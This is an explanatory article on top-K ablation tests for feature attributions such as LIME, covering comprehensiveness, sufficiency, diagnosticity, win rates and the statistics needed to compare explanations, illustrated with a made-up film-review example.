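# Can top-K ablation tests tell good feature attributions from bad ones?

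## What does a top-K ablation test measure?

A feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each feature of the input (such as a word, a sentence, a region of an image, or a column in a table) contributed to it. Dozens of methods compute such scores, and they often disagree. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Nobody has the true scores to check them against. The usual substitute is a top-K ablation test, which removes the K features with the highest scores, runs the model again, and measures how far the output has moved.

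A classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative might give the ten-word review "This film has a wonderful cast and a moving story" a 0.92 probability of being positive. An attribution for that output might score "wonderful" at 0.31, "moving" at 0.24, "story" at 0.06, "cast" at 0.05 and "film" at 0.03, with the other five words near zero. The review and its numbers, here and below, are made up for illustration. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a widely used method that obtains such scores by querying the model on many altered copies of the input and fitting a simple linear model to the results.

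### Faithfulness and plausibility

The scores for the review look right because most people would also pick out "wonderful" and "moving", but the classifier may have reached 0.92 in some other way. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people, should be kept separate from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model's output depended on.

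They illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may act on reasons that had nothing to do with the prediction. They also imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because the nicer-looking highlights go with the correct answers, but none of the highlights would explain the model's predictions.

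An attribution can also look wrong to a reader and still be correct. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was 94% accurate on held-out data. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A reader wouldn't choose these words as evidence about religion, but if the classifier relied on them anyway, a more sensible-looking list would have been wrong.

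Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement, because anyone who could tell by looking that an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. The evidence therefore has to come from the model's behaviour. They also want faithfulness to be a matter of degree, because any explanation short of the whole model loses something. An ablation test at least has the right form, since it is based on the model's behaviour and produces a numerical score.

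### Running the test

The tester begins by sorting the features by score. For the review, that gives "wonderful", "moving", "story", "cast", "film" and then the rest.

Next, the tester picks K. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people marked the evidence for each answer, sets K to the average length of the human markings in each dataset. This works only where such markings exist. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Zaman and Belinkov, 2022) points out that a K that varies by dataset also makes scores hard to compare across datasets. The common remedy is to repeat the test at several values of K and average the results. *ERASER* uses the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. On short texts, different percentages can give the same number of tokens. *The Out-of-Distribution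 Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) rounds up the number of tokens to keep, so 5% and 10% of a ten-word review both come to one word.

The tester then needs a replacement rule, which fixes what goes in the place of a removed feature. For text, the simplest rule is to delete the word and close the gap. Hase and colleagues compare deletion with four alternatives:

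- put the model's special mask token in the word's place;
- set the vector that represents the word to zero;
- block the network's attention to the word, so that no other part of the text can draw on it;
- average the model's predictions over words that a language model would put in the gap.

For images, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, replaced nine-by-nine-pixel squares with random values. They chose random values because they considered a region highly relevant if changing it in arbitrary ways lowers the model's score.

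The choice of replacement rule affects the result. Hase and colleagues observe that a feature is important only relative to an altered input in which something else replaces it. Comparing *wonderful* with a blank, for example, is different from comparing it with *mediocre*. *ICE* (2026), a study of faithfulness tests on language models, also concludes that the outcome depends on the rule.

Finally, the tester runs the model on the altered input and records the new probability of the class that the model originally predicted. The tester uses this class even if the prediction was wrong, because wrong predictions need explaining too.

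*Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes 26 attribution methods that all simulate the removal of features. They differ in how they remove features, which model behaviour they analyse and how they summarise each feature's influence. A top-K test involves the same kinds of choice, so it can resemble the method it is supposed to grade. The resemblance is closest for word omission, which scores each word by how much the probability falls when that word alone is deleted. If the tester also deletes words, no other attribution can beat word omission at K = 1, because its top word is by construction the one whose deletion lowers the probability most.

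### The scores

Write p(x) for the probability of the predicted class on the full input x, and R for the K top-ranked features. DeYoung and colleagues define two scores:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without R)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(R alone)

Both are drops in probability and can run from −1 to 1. A good attribution should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. (The second name is confusing: a *low* sufficiency score means that the top features do suffice.)

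In the review, with K = 2, deleting "wonderful" and "moving" leaves "This film has a cast and a story", and the probability of "positive" falls from 0.92 to 0.55, so comprehensiveness is 0.37. Deleting two words picked at random, say "has" and "cast", lowers the probability only to about 0.88, for a score of 0.04. To measure sufficiency, we keep only the chosen words and delete the rest. The probability is 0.89 on "wonderful moving", for a sufficiency of 0.03, and 0.54 on "has cast", for a sufficiency of 0.38.

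*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies both scores to six language models and describes the pair as a way to distinguish "necessary" from "nearly sufficient" evidence. A word can be one without being the other. Suppose that "wonderful" on its own gets 0.84, and the review without it still gets 0.76 because "moving" remains. Then "wonderful" is nearly sufficient for the prediction but not necessary.

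Both scores can be negative. Comprehensiveness is negative when the model becomes more confident after its supposed reasons are removed, which DeYoung and colleagues call counter-intuitive if the reasons were real. Sufficiency is negative when the model is more confident on the top features alone than on the full text, and this counts in the attribution's favour.

Averaging over K came from work on images. Samek and colleagues extended an earlier test by Bach and colleagues, who had flipped single pixels in black-and-white pictures. They removed regions one at a time, most relevant first, and plotted the model's output after each step. A good ranking makes the curve fall steeply at the start, which leaves a large area above it. Their summary score is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

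AOPC = [sum over k from 0 to L of f(x) − f(x after k removals)] ÷ (L + 1)

f is the model's score for the class, L is the number of steps, and the result is averaged over all images. The original experiments used 100 steps, which covered 15.7% of each image. DeYoung and colleagues adapted the formula to text, using percentage steps instead of single regions.

*Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) uses steps of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50%, or one to five words of a ten-word review. The following probabilities of "positive" at each step are made up.

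| K | Word added to the top K | Without the top K | Top K alone | Without K random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wonderful | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 2 | moving | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 3 | story | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| 4 | cast | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 5 | film | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

Removing the top words produces drops of 0.16, 0.37, 0.45, 0.48 and 0.51, a total of 1.97. The *ERASER* formula counts the untouched review as a sixth point with a drop of zero and divides by six, for an average comprehensiveness of 0.33. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) divides by the five steps, which would give 0.39. The random order gets 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the divisor. The divisor doesn't change which attribution scores higher, but anyone comparing figures across papers should check it. Average sufficiency for the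 top words, over five steps, is 0.02.

Decision-flip scores use the predicted label and ignore the probability behind it. There are two common ones:

most informative token = 1 if removing the top-ranked feature changes the label, otherwise 0

fraction of tokens = the smallest K whose removal changes the label ÷ the number of features

A lower fraction is better, and the fraction is 1 if the label never changes. In the review, removing "wonderful" leaves the probability at 0.76, which is still positive, so the single-token score is 0, the same as for removing a random word. The third removal lowers the probability below one half and flips the label to negative, so the fraction of tokens is 3/10, or 0.3. If the random order removes "wonderful" and "moving" only at its sixth and seventh steps and the label flips then, its fraction is 0.7.

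The procedure of erasing items in ranked order until the decision flips goes back to *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019). Serrano and Smith set attention weights (the weights with which the network combines information from different words or sentences) to zero rather than removing words, and compared the results with those of a random ranking. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021) applied flip scores to the input words. Before they modified the attention mechanism, removing the single top-ranked word changed the decision in only 5.4% to 11.7% of cases on average, depending on the type of attention and the ranking, so on most texts the single-token score is 0 whether the ranking is good or bad.

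*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses a hybrid version. It keeps the names comprehensiveness and sufficiency but counts changed and unchanged decisions, averaged over K. On the review, with K from one to five, a comprehensiveness score of this kind would be 0.6, because three of the five removals flip the label.

These scores can rank the same attributions differently. Chan and colleagues show four attributions for one classifier's prediction for the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME's attribution ranks best of the four by the fraction of tokens and worst by sufficiency.

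### The inference behind the scores

Every version of the test assumes that if the top-ranked features mattered to the output, removing them should change it more than removing the same number of other features. When the tester observes a larger change, they conclude that the features mattered. Tropeano and colleagues, for instance, removed attention layers from five language models and used comprehensiveness and sufficiency to judge how this affected the faithfulness of LIME and of Kernel SHAP, a method that approximates a game-theoretic division of credit among features. They take a high comprehensiveness score to suggest that an attribution is faithful.

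The comparison with other features is essential because the same raw score can mean different things on different datasets. When DeYoung and colleagues ranked tokens at random, average sufficiency was 0.330 on film reviews and 0.487 on a dataset of sentence pairs. A score of 0.32 would be close to chance on the reviews and a clear improvement on the sentence pairs. They averaged ten random runs. Averaging helps because a single random draw can easily include the evidence by luck. In a ten-word review containing "wonderful" and "moving", for example, 17 of the 45 possible pairs of words include at least one of the two.

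Even with a fair comparison, we need further assumptions to conclude that an attribution is faithful because the output changed more. Jacovi and Goldberg identify one they call the linearity assumption, which is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. They describe it as a working assumption in the literature, without endorsing it. In the review, it would mean that "wonderful" contributes the same amount whether or not "moving" is there.

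The tester must also assume that the replacement rule only removes information. The fall from 0.92 to 0.55 should come from the missing praise, not from the model's response to an off-distribution input (one unlike the texts it was trained on).

The test also relies on the evidence being something present in the input, which the tester can remove. Samek and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 3, which is recognizable partly because it lacks the strokes on the left that would make it an 8. A map that highlights the whole digit does not show this.

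Two attributions with the same top K features also get the same score at that K, however differently they weight those features, as Zhao and Aletras (2023) object in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*. One could give "wonderful" and "moving" 0.31 and 0.24, another could give them 0.54 and 0.01, and both would score 0.37. Averaging over several values of K makes the score depend on the order of the features, but not on the sizes of their weights.

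Lastly, a top-K ablation test only supports claims about how a model's outputs depend on its inputs. *ICE* calls this behavioural faithfulness and contrasts it with mechanistic faithfulness, which would require examining the model's internal representations. A drop of 0.37 is evidence that the classifier's output depended on "wonderful" and "moving", but it doesn't show how the network combined them.

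## What should a valid test be able to tell apart, and what would failure mean?

One way to check a top-K ablation test, or any other measure, is to try it on cases where we already know the answer. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026), a paper about measuring social concepts from text, calls this known-groups validity, meaning that a good measure should separate groups the researcher has specified in advance as high and low. For attributions, the high group would contain faithful explanations and the low group unfaithful ones.

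Without the true scores, testers have to compare attributions against explanations that should be worse because of how they were produced. They can pick K features at random, take a list of important features from another model, or prompt the model itself to list the features that mattered. If LIME's attribution fails to beat one of these alternatives, the meaning of that failure depends on which one it was.

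### What each comparison controls for

Deleting any two words from a ten-word review may lower the classifier's confidence, because the remaining sentence is shorter and odder. Testers can measure this general damage by deleting words chosen by random explanations. For a fair comparison, each random explanation should select the same number of words from the same review, and the tester should use the same replacement rule. Researchers summarise the result as a win rate (the share of matched random explanations that an explanation outscores) or as diagnosticity (how often a metric scores the more faithful of two explanations higher).

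Random words are a weak baseline, though. Half the words in "This film has a wonderful cast and a moving story" are function words like "a", "has" and "and". Someone who had never used the classifier could beat most random pairs by choosing the two adjectives. Beating random words shows that a list contains words that matter more than average, but not that finding them required probing the model.

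An explanation from another model is harder to tell apart from the classifier's own because both models have learned the same task. If the other model's top words score as well as the classifier's, the test may only be detecting which words matter for judging film reviews in general. Psychologists have a similar check called discriminant validity. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) gives the example that a tool for measuring depression should be distinguishable from one for measuring anxiety. A tool seems to fail the check if it predicts outcomes related to something else as well as it predicts those it was meant for. According to the paper, there is no principled threshold for how big the difference has to be.

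This comparison only works if the two models rely on different features. Two good sentiment classifiers probably both rely on "wonderful", so a tie would be the correct result. A better comparison would pair the newsgroup classifier that relied on the header word "Posting" with a classifier trained on the same posts without their headers. The header-free classifier could not have learned that "Posting" goes with atheism, so its top words should score worse when the tester removes them from the original classifier's input.

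Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied the same logic to simulatability, which is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related inputs. To test whether any plausible explanation would help, whichever model wrote it, they replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points on a scale where 100 means the explanation removes all of the observer's errors. The same-answer rule makes sense for ablation tests too, since a model that called the review negative would be giving reasons for a different output.

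A language model asked which words mattered might just name the words a reader would expect, so testing self-generated explanations helps show whether a plausible guess scores as well as a measurement. *Mind the Gap*, a study of models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on three classification tasks, found that self-generated explanations largely agree with human judgement but don't fully follow the model's decision process. If they score the same as LIME's explanations, the test may be giving credit to words that are merely plausible.

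Self-generated explanations may not belong in the low group, however. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that they are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection, while Mayne and colleagues interpret their result as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. A tie with a self-generated explanation is therefore weaker evidence against the test than a tie with random words. *From Plausible to Actionable* also points out that the same model can give different answers and explanations on different runs. The tester should at least make sure that the explanation and the answer come from the same run.

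Image research has a cleaner version of the plausible guess. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) included an edge detector among the methods it compared. The detector produces maps that look much like attributions, but it doesn't use the network.

### Four readings of a tie

Suppose that LIME's top two words and a self-generated pair both get a comprehensiveness score of 0.06. Identical pairs always tie, so the tester should compare the lists first. If the words differ, the tie has four possible readings:

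- the test is insensitive, and would miss a real difference;
- the computed attribution is bad, so it does no better than its rival;
- both explanations are good;
- the model barely depends on any small set of words, so there is little for an explanation to find.

The tied score alone isn't enough to tell which reading is right. It helps to also know the average score for random words and the highest score that any set of K words can reach on the same test. With ten words and K = 2, the tester can find the highest score by trying all 45 pairs. A 100-word text has about 75 million possible sets of five, so the tester needs a shortcut.

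Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, searched for high-scoring word rankings with beam search, which builds rankings one word at a time and keeps only the most promising partial rankings at each step. On sentences averaging 19 words, average comprehensiveness was 0.218 for random rankings, 0.682 for LIME's and 0.740 for those found by the search. LIME therefore achieved 89% of the search's improvement over random. The search might exploit quirks of the model instead of finding the words it relies on, but Zhou and Shah checked for this and found no strong evidence of it.

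The made-up comprehensiveness scores below show how the two reference points help to separate three of the readings.

| Random words | The tied explanations | Best pair found | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.37 | The computed attribution is bad, and so is its rival |
| 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.37 | Both explanations are good |
| 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | The model barely depends on any two words |

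The reference points have to come from the model under test, because perfect attributions can score differently on different models. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two toy models that add up the weights of four features. When all four features are present, the true attributions are the weights. The first model has weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so removing the features in the correct order gives cumulative drops of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, for an average of 0.75. The second has weights of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, which give drops of 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, for an average of 0.90.

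The same thing happens with real language models. On one dataset, Edin and colleagues found that the highest attainable score averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the former and poor for the latter. They propose rescaling each score by the lowest and highest values that any ranking could get on that model and input:

normalised score = (score − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest)

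An insensitive test is harder to rule out. It could produce the last row of the table even if the model relied heavily on two words. Tests that count decision flips are especially prone to this. Measuring the model's probability would help, and so would using a larger K, which also removes redundant words. If the probability falls steadily as K increases, the test is working and the model's evidence is spread out.

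A more direct check is to run the test on a model whose rules we can read. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) did this with decision trees, whose rules show which features produced each output. Even in this simple setting, every metric in the study gave far worse results than the true value. If a test can't identify the features a decision tree used, a tie on a language model is very weak evidence against LIME.

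Another option is to damage an explanation on purpose. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, degraded explanations by known amounts and checked whether six metrics gave the damaged versions worse scores. Infidelity, which compares the changes in output that an attribution predicts with those that actually occur, failed this check on shuffled explanations. Measures of complexity and sparseness gave the damaged explanations better scores than the intact ones, which is less surprising because they only measure how concentrated the scores are. But when a damaged explanation doesn't score worse, this method can't show whether the test is insensitive or the original attribution was bad, because shuffling scores that were already wrong doesn't make them worse.

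### How many inputs the comparison needs

All four readings depend on the tie being real. A small experiment may have too little data to show a difference.

Suppose that removing LIME's top word flips the label on 20 of 100 reviews, and removing the self-generated top word flips it on 15 of another 100. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 100 + 0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 100) = 0.054

or 5.4 points, which is larger than the 5-point gap. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −5.5 to 15.5 points. LIME could be much better than its rival or somewhat worse.

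The number of inputs needed in each arm is

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ gap²

where 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level and 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size if it is real. With separate inputs, σ² is 0.16 + 0.1275 = 0.2875, and N comes to about 900 per arm. With 100 per arm, the chance of detecting a real 5-point gap is only about 15%. A tester who compares five explanations with one another also has ten pairs to worry about. Dividing the 5% level by ten, a standard correction, raises the requirement from 900 to about 1,500.

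Fortunately, the tester can remove both sets of words from the same reviews. Some reviews are easy to flip whichever words go, and comparing the explanations within each review cancels out much of this variation. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the variance for paired yes/no outcomes with rates a and b:

σ² = a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) − 2ρ√[a(1 − a) × b(1 − b)]

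Here ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. If ρ is 0.5, about 450 reviews are enough. Kotawala found that pairing reduced the required number of inputs by a median factor of 2.15 across 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard of language models.

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), a paper on underpowered experiments in language processing, describes McNemar's test as the standard one for paired data like this. The test uses only the inputs on which the two outcomes differ. Suppose both removals flip the label on 10 of 100 reviews, only LIME's does on another 10, and only the self-generated one does on another 5. The rates are again 20% and 15%. The test statistic is (10 − 5)² ÷ (10 + 5) = 1.67, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

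We can't infer from this that the two explanations are equally good. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, call this kind of inference one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature. To show equivalence, the tester has to set bounds in advance on which differences are too small to matter, then show that the true difference probably lies between them. The usual procedure uses two one-sided tests, one to reject differences above the upper bound and one to reject differences below the lower bound. This amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the bounds.

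If the equivalence bounds are 5 points in either direction, the example with separate reviews is inconclusive. Its 90% interval runs from −3.8 to 13.8, so the tester can conclude neither that the explanations differ nor that they are equivalent. With 2,000 reviews per arm and flip rates of 17.5% and 17%, the interval would run from about −1.5 to 2.5, and the tester could call the two explanations equivalent on this score. If there is truly no difference, an 80% chance of showing equivalence requires about 1,000 separate reviews per arm, roughly as many as are needed to demonstrate a 5-point difference.

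*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends basing equivalence bounds on the smallest effect of interest. For an ablation test, one sensible choice would be a fraction of the gap between the effect of ablating random words and the effect of ablating the best set found. A five-point difference is small if that gap is 50 points, but not if it is 6.

### When two scores pick different winners

Even with unlimited data, the winner can depend on the choice of score. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this with a toy model that has four features, each present or absent. The model's score is 20 when all four are present. With only two features present, it is as follows:

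| Features present | Model's score |
|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 7 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 |
| 1 and 4 | 5 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 |

(Dividing everything by 20 would turn the scores into probabilities without changing any ranking.)

An explanation that picks features 2 and 3 beats one that picks 3 and 4 on sufficiency but loses to it on comprehensiveness. Keeping only 2 and 3 lowers the score by 13, while keeping only 3 and 4 lowers it by 14. Removing 2 and 3 leaves 1 and 4 and lowers the score by 15, while removing 3 and 4 leaves 1 and 2 and lowers it by 19.

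The proof's third attribution assigns each of the four features the amount the model's score drops when that feature alone is removed, which gives 12, 3, 2 and 1. Its infidelity is zero, the best possible. Yet its top two features, 1 and 2, do worst of the three pairs on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Adding a feature never lowers the toy model's score, so the model isn't especially strange.

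Shanklin and colleagues argue that this happens because a list of features can stand for several different claims about the model, not because of measurement error. The claim may be that the prediction depends on these features (tested by comprehensiveness), that these features are enough to support the prediction (tested by sufficiency), or that the weights predict how far the output will move (tested by infidelity). They rewrote eight published criteria in a common form and found that the criteria differ in which altered inputs they use, what they count as a favourable response from the model, and how they combine the results. They conclude that the choice of criterion has to depend on what the explanation is for.

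Their main example is the notice that US lenders must send to rejected applicants, stating the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and high credit utilisation together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it without the other. Delinquency adds 3 on its own, and credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each feature, so a notice with two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries. Removing those two lowers the risk score by 5.5, but removing delinquency and high utilisation would lower it by 7. A top-2 ablation test would therefore rank the Shapley selection lower, even though the Shapley values correctly divide the increase in risk score among the four features.

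This fits an account that *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes, in which validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and not to the test itself. Comprehensiveness might be a valid basis for concluding that an output depended on certain words, but not for concluding that LIME estimated their weights badly.

Reversals also occur with real classifiers. Tomsett and colleagues compared four attribution methods and their edge detector on a neural network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. When they replaced the most relevant pixels first with average values, a gradient-based method ranked first. When they started with the least relevant pixels, so that a slower fall was better, the same method ranked last and the edge detector ranked in the top two. This was partly because replacing an edge with an average colour changes its contrast but leaves it visible.

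*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) tests whether metrics are reliable, meaning that they give consistent results, because validity can't be tested directly without true attributions. A valid metric must be reliable, but reliability isn't enough to make a metric useful. For example, the paper includes a deliberately broken metric that is perfectly consistent because it returns the same score for everything.

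Their tests checked whether a metric ranks the methods in the same order on different images, whether the scores of different methods rise and fall together across images, and whether different metrics agree about the same method. They measured the consistency of the rankings with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the order is the same on every image and 0 if it is random. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the experiment was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector. With random colours in place of average values, it was 0.13. An attribution method could therefore have the best average score over the 10,000 test images and still score worse than another method on the next one.

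Tomsett and colleagues tested only one network and one dataset, and they present their experiment as an illustration that these metrics can be unreliable. Low agreement between images may come from the attribution method rather than the metric, since a method might really be more faithful on frogs than on ships. They acknowledge that the model, the attribution method and the metric are so closely coupled that it is very hard to tell which of them causes the inconsistency.

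## Do the tests separate computed attributions from random ones?

Random explanations ought to be the easiest opponents for a computed attribution, because nothing about the model goes into making them. Chan and colleagues used this contrast to grade six faithfulness scores, and they introduced the term diagnosticity for the result. If u and v are two explanations of the same output, then

diagnosticity = P(the score prefers u, given that u is more faithful than v)

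A perfect score would have a diagnosticity of 100%. A score that chose at random and never produced a tie would have 50%.

Chan and colleagues had no ground truth for which of two explanations is more faithful, so they built pairs in which one very likely was. For each pair, they drew a text from the test set and explained the classifier's output with one of six methods picked at random: LIME, word omission or one of four gradient attributions. For the other explanation, they gave every word a random score between 0 and 1. They made 8,000 pairs for each combination of classifier and dataset. The classifiers were BERT, a pretrained transformer, and a smaller convolutional network (CNN). The datasets were single sentences from film reviews, full-length film reviews, and news stories on four topics.

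The table gives each score's diagnosticity, averaged over the three datasets, and the average number of times the tester has to run the model.

| Score | BERT | CNN | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Importance correlation | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Fraction of tokens | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
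| Most informative token | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

(Monotonicity adds words back from least to most important and checks whether the probability rises along with their scores. Importance correlation checks whether the probability is lower without the words that have higher scores.)

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency rated the computed attribution better than the random one in about three quarters of the 8,000 pairs. Coin tosses would nearly always give a result within about a point of 50%, so the two tests respond to something that computed attributions have and random ones lack. Their failures in the other quarter hardly matter when a tester averages over thousands of texts, but they make a comparison on a single text weak evidence.

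For BERT, comprehensiveness did better than sufficiency on all three datasets. Chan and colleagues suggest this is because a transformer's representation of each word depends on all the others, so deleting a few important words disturbs the representations of all the remaining words. For the CNN, sufficiency did slightly better on two of the three datasets.

### Ties and the 8% figure

The most-informative-token score's 8% is far below the 50% expected from a coin toss because Chan and colleagues counted ties as misses. Ties are common because deleting one word rarely changes a label, and when neither explanation's top word does so, both score 0. Chan and colleagues estimate that the score fails to distinguish between up to 86% of explanations.

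Suppose that deleting the computed top word flips the label on 10% of texts, deleting a random word flips it on 2%, and the two outcomes are independent. The computed attribution then wins 9.8% of pairs, loses 1.8% and ties 88.4%. Counting ties as misses gives a diagnosticity of 9.8%, and giving them half credit gives 54%. Leaving ties out gives 84%, but that figure covers only the 11.6% of pairs where the test shows a difference.

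Zhao and Aletras also counted ties as misses, and their results are harder to explain. On four datasets, two of which Chan and colleagues had also used, they found a diagnosticity of 39.4% for comprehensiveness and 34.9% for sufficiency. For BERT on single sentences from film reviews, they measured 40.9% for comprehensiveness, while Chan and colleagues measured 75.4%.

Some of the gap could be due to ties. Zhao and Aletras replace a negative drop in probability with zero, so an attribution and its random counterpart both score zero if the model becomes more confident whichever set of words is removed. But they average over five values of K, and two averages match exactly only if the drops agree at every K or the differences cancel out. The computed attributions win 39.4% of comparisons, so they would win more often than they lose only if more than 21% of pairs were ties, which seems like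 a lot.

The studies also tested different methods. Zhao and Aletras included attention and gradient attributions, but not LIME or word omission. This can't be the whole explanation either, because integrated gradients, which both studies tested, scored only 42.8% in Zhao and Aletras's experiments. They point out that a random selection spreads over the whole text and, once K is large enough, contains sufficient information to be hard to beat. In their experiments, diagnosticity generally fell as K grew.

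Their proposed alternative blanks out part of each word's vector in proportion to the word's attribution score, instead of deleting whole words. It raised the two figures to 52.9% and 46.2%, still close to chance. Neither study gives a definitive figure for the diagnosticity of comprehensiveness.

### The assumption behind the percentages

Chan and colleagues acknowledge a paradox in their method. To test whether a faithfulness score identifies the more faithful explanation in a pair, they must already know which one it is, and that is what faithfulness scores are supposed to determine. They get around this by assuming that a computed attribution is very likely to be better than random numbers, because it draws on the model's behaviour.

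They also work out how much damage a wrong assumption can do. Let ε be the share of pairs in which the computed attribution is not really better, D the true diagnosticity, and w the rate at which the score prefers the computed attribution in those bad pairs. Then

observed rate = (1 − ε) × D + ε × w

If ε is small, the observed rate is close to D. If ε were 0.2, BERT's observed rate of 76.7% could reflect a true diagnosticity anywhere from 71% (w = 1) to 96% (w = 0).

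A high w is plausible because LIME and word omission resemble the test. They could score well even where the model's response to broken sentences makes both their attributions and the test results misleading.

The assumption is reasonable for comparing scores with one another. But this study can't show whether LIME beats random words, because Chan and colleagues assumed it does. The 76% is evidence about the scores and the attributions together, because it would have been near 50% if either had been worthless. It isn't evidence about LIME in particular, since they pooled LIME with five other methods and gave no separate figure for it. Even if LIME had lost all its pairs, the other five could have produced BERT's average by winning 92% of theirs.

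Chan and colleagues suggest that future work use a transparent model, such as a linear regression, whose true attributions are known. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) instead edits models so that the right explanation is known in advance. Shanklin and colleagues add that knowing how reliably a score measures a requirement doesn't establish that the requirement is the right one. A score could separate computed attributions from random ones every time and still test the wrong claim about the model.

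### Win rates on language models

*ICE*, by Abhinaba Basu and Pavan Chakraborty, makes no assumption about which explanation is better. It keeps the top 20% of an attribution's tokens, removes the rest and measures how much of the prediction survives:

retention = [p(R alone) − p(empty input)] ÷ [p(x) − p(empty input)]

In the ten-word film review, the top 20% of words are "wonderful" and "moving". If the classifier gives an empty input a probability of 0.50, their retention is (0.89 − 0.50) ÷ (0.92 − 0.50) = 0.93. Retention for "has" and "cast" is 0.10. Basu and Chakraborty repeat the calculation with 50 random sets of the same size, and the win rate is the share of these sets that the attribution beats. Because it is based on retention, the win rate tests sufficiency, not comprehensiveness.

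They applied the test to seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using 500 texts from each of four English datasets. They examined attention and gradient attributions, but not LIME. The table shows the average win rate over the seven models when the unselected words are deleted, with the lowest and highest single-model rates in brackets.

| Dataset | Attention | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
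| Short film reviews | 57% (45–68) | 47% (41–56) |
| Full-length film reviews | 69% (44–95) | 65% (43–91) |
| Sentence pairs | 73% (64–86) | 59% (30–97) |
| News topics | 56% (48–71) | 49% (39–61) |

The results vary more between models than between datasets. On the sentence pairs, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, gradient attributions beat 97% of random sets for Llama 3.1 and 30% for GPT-2.

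GPT-2's figures need particular care. In a separate experiment that varied the prompt's wording, GPT-2 answered only 31% of the sentence pairs correctly on the standard prompt, about what guessing among three answers would give. Its gradient attributions had win rates of 15%, 24% and 69% on three different prompts.

### Are a third of the configurations worse than random?

Basu and Chakraborty call an attribution "anti-faithful" if its win rate is below 50%. They count 18 such cases among the 56 combinations of model, dataset and method, and 14 of the 18 are gradient attributions. Most of the 18 win rates are close to 50%. Only two are below 40%, which is the cut-off for "anti-faithful" in the colour key of their chart. Those two are gradient attributions for GPT-2 on sentence pairs (29.5%) and DeepSeek on news (39.1%).

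The paper gives confidence intervals for only a few configurations. One of these has a win rate of 34.2%, with a 95% interval of ±5.5 points. If the intervals for the 18 configurations are about as wide, nine of them include 50%, and the other nine configurations have win rates from 29.5% to 44.2%.

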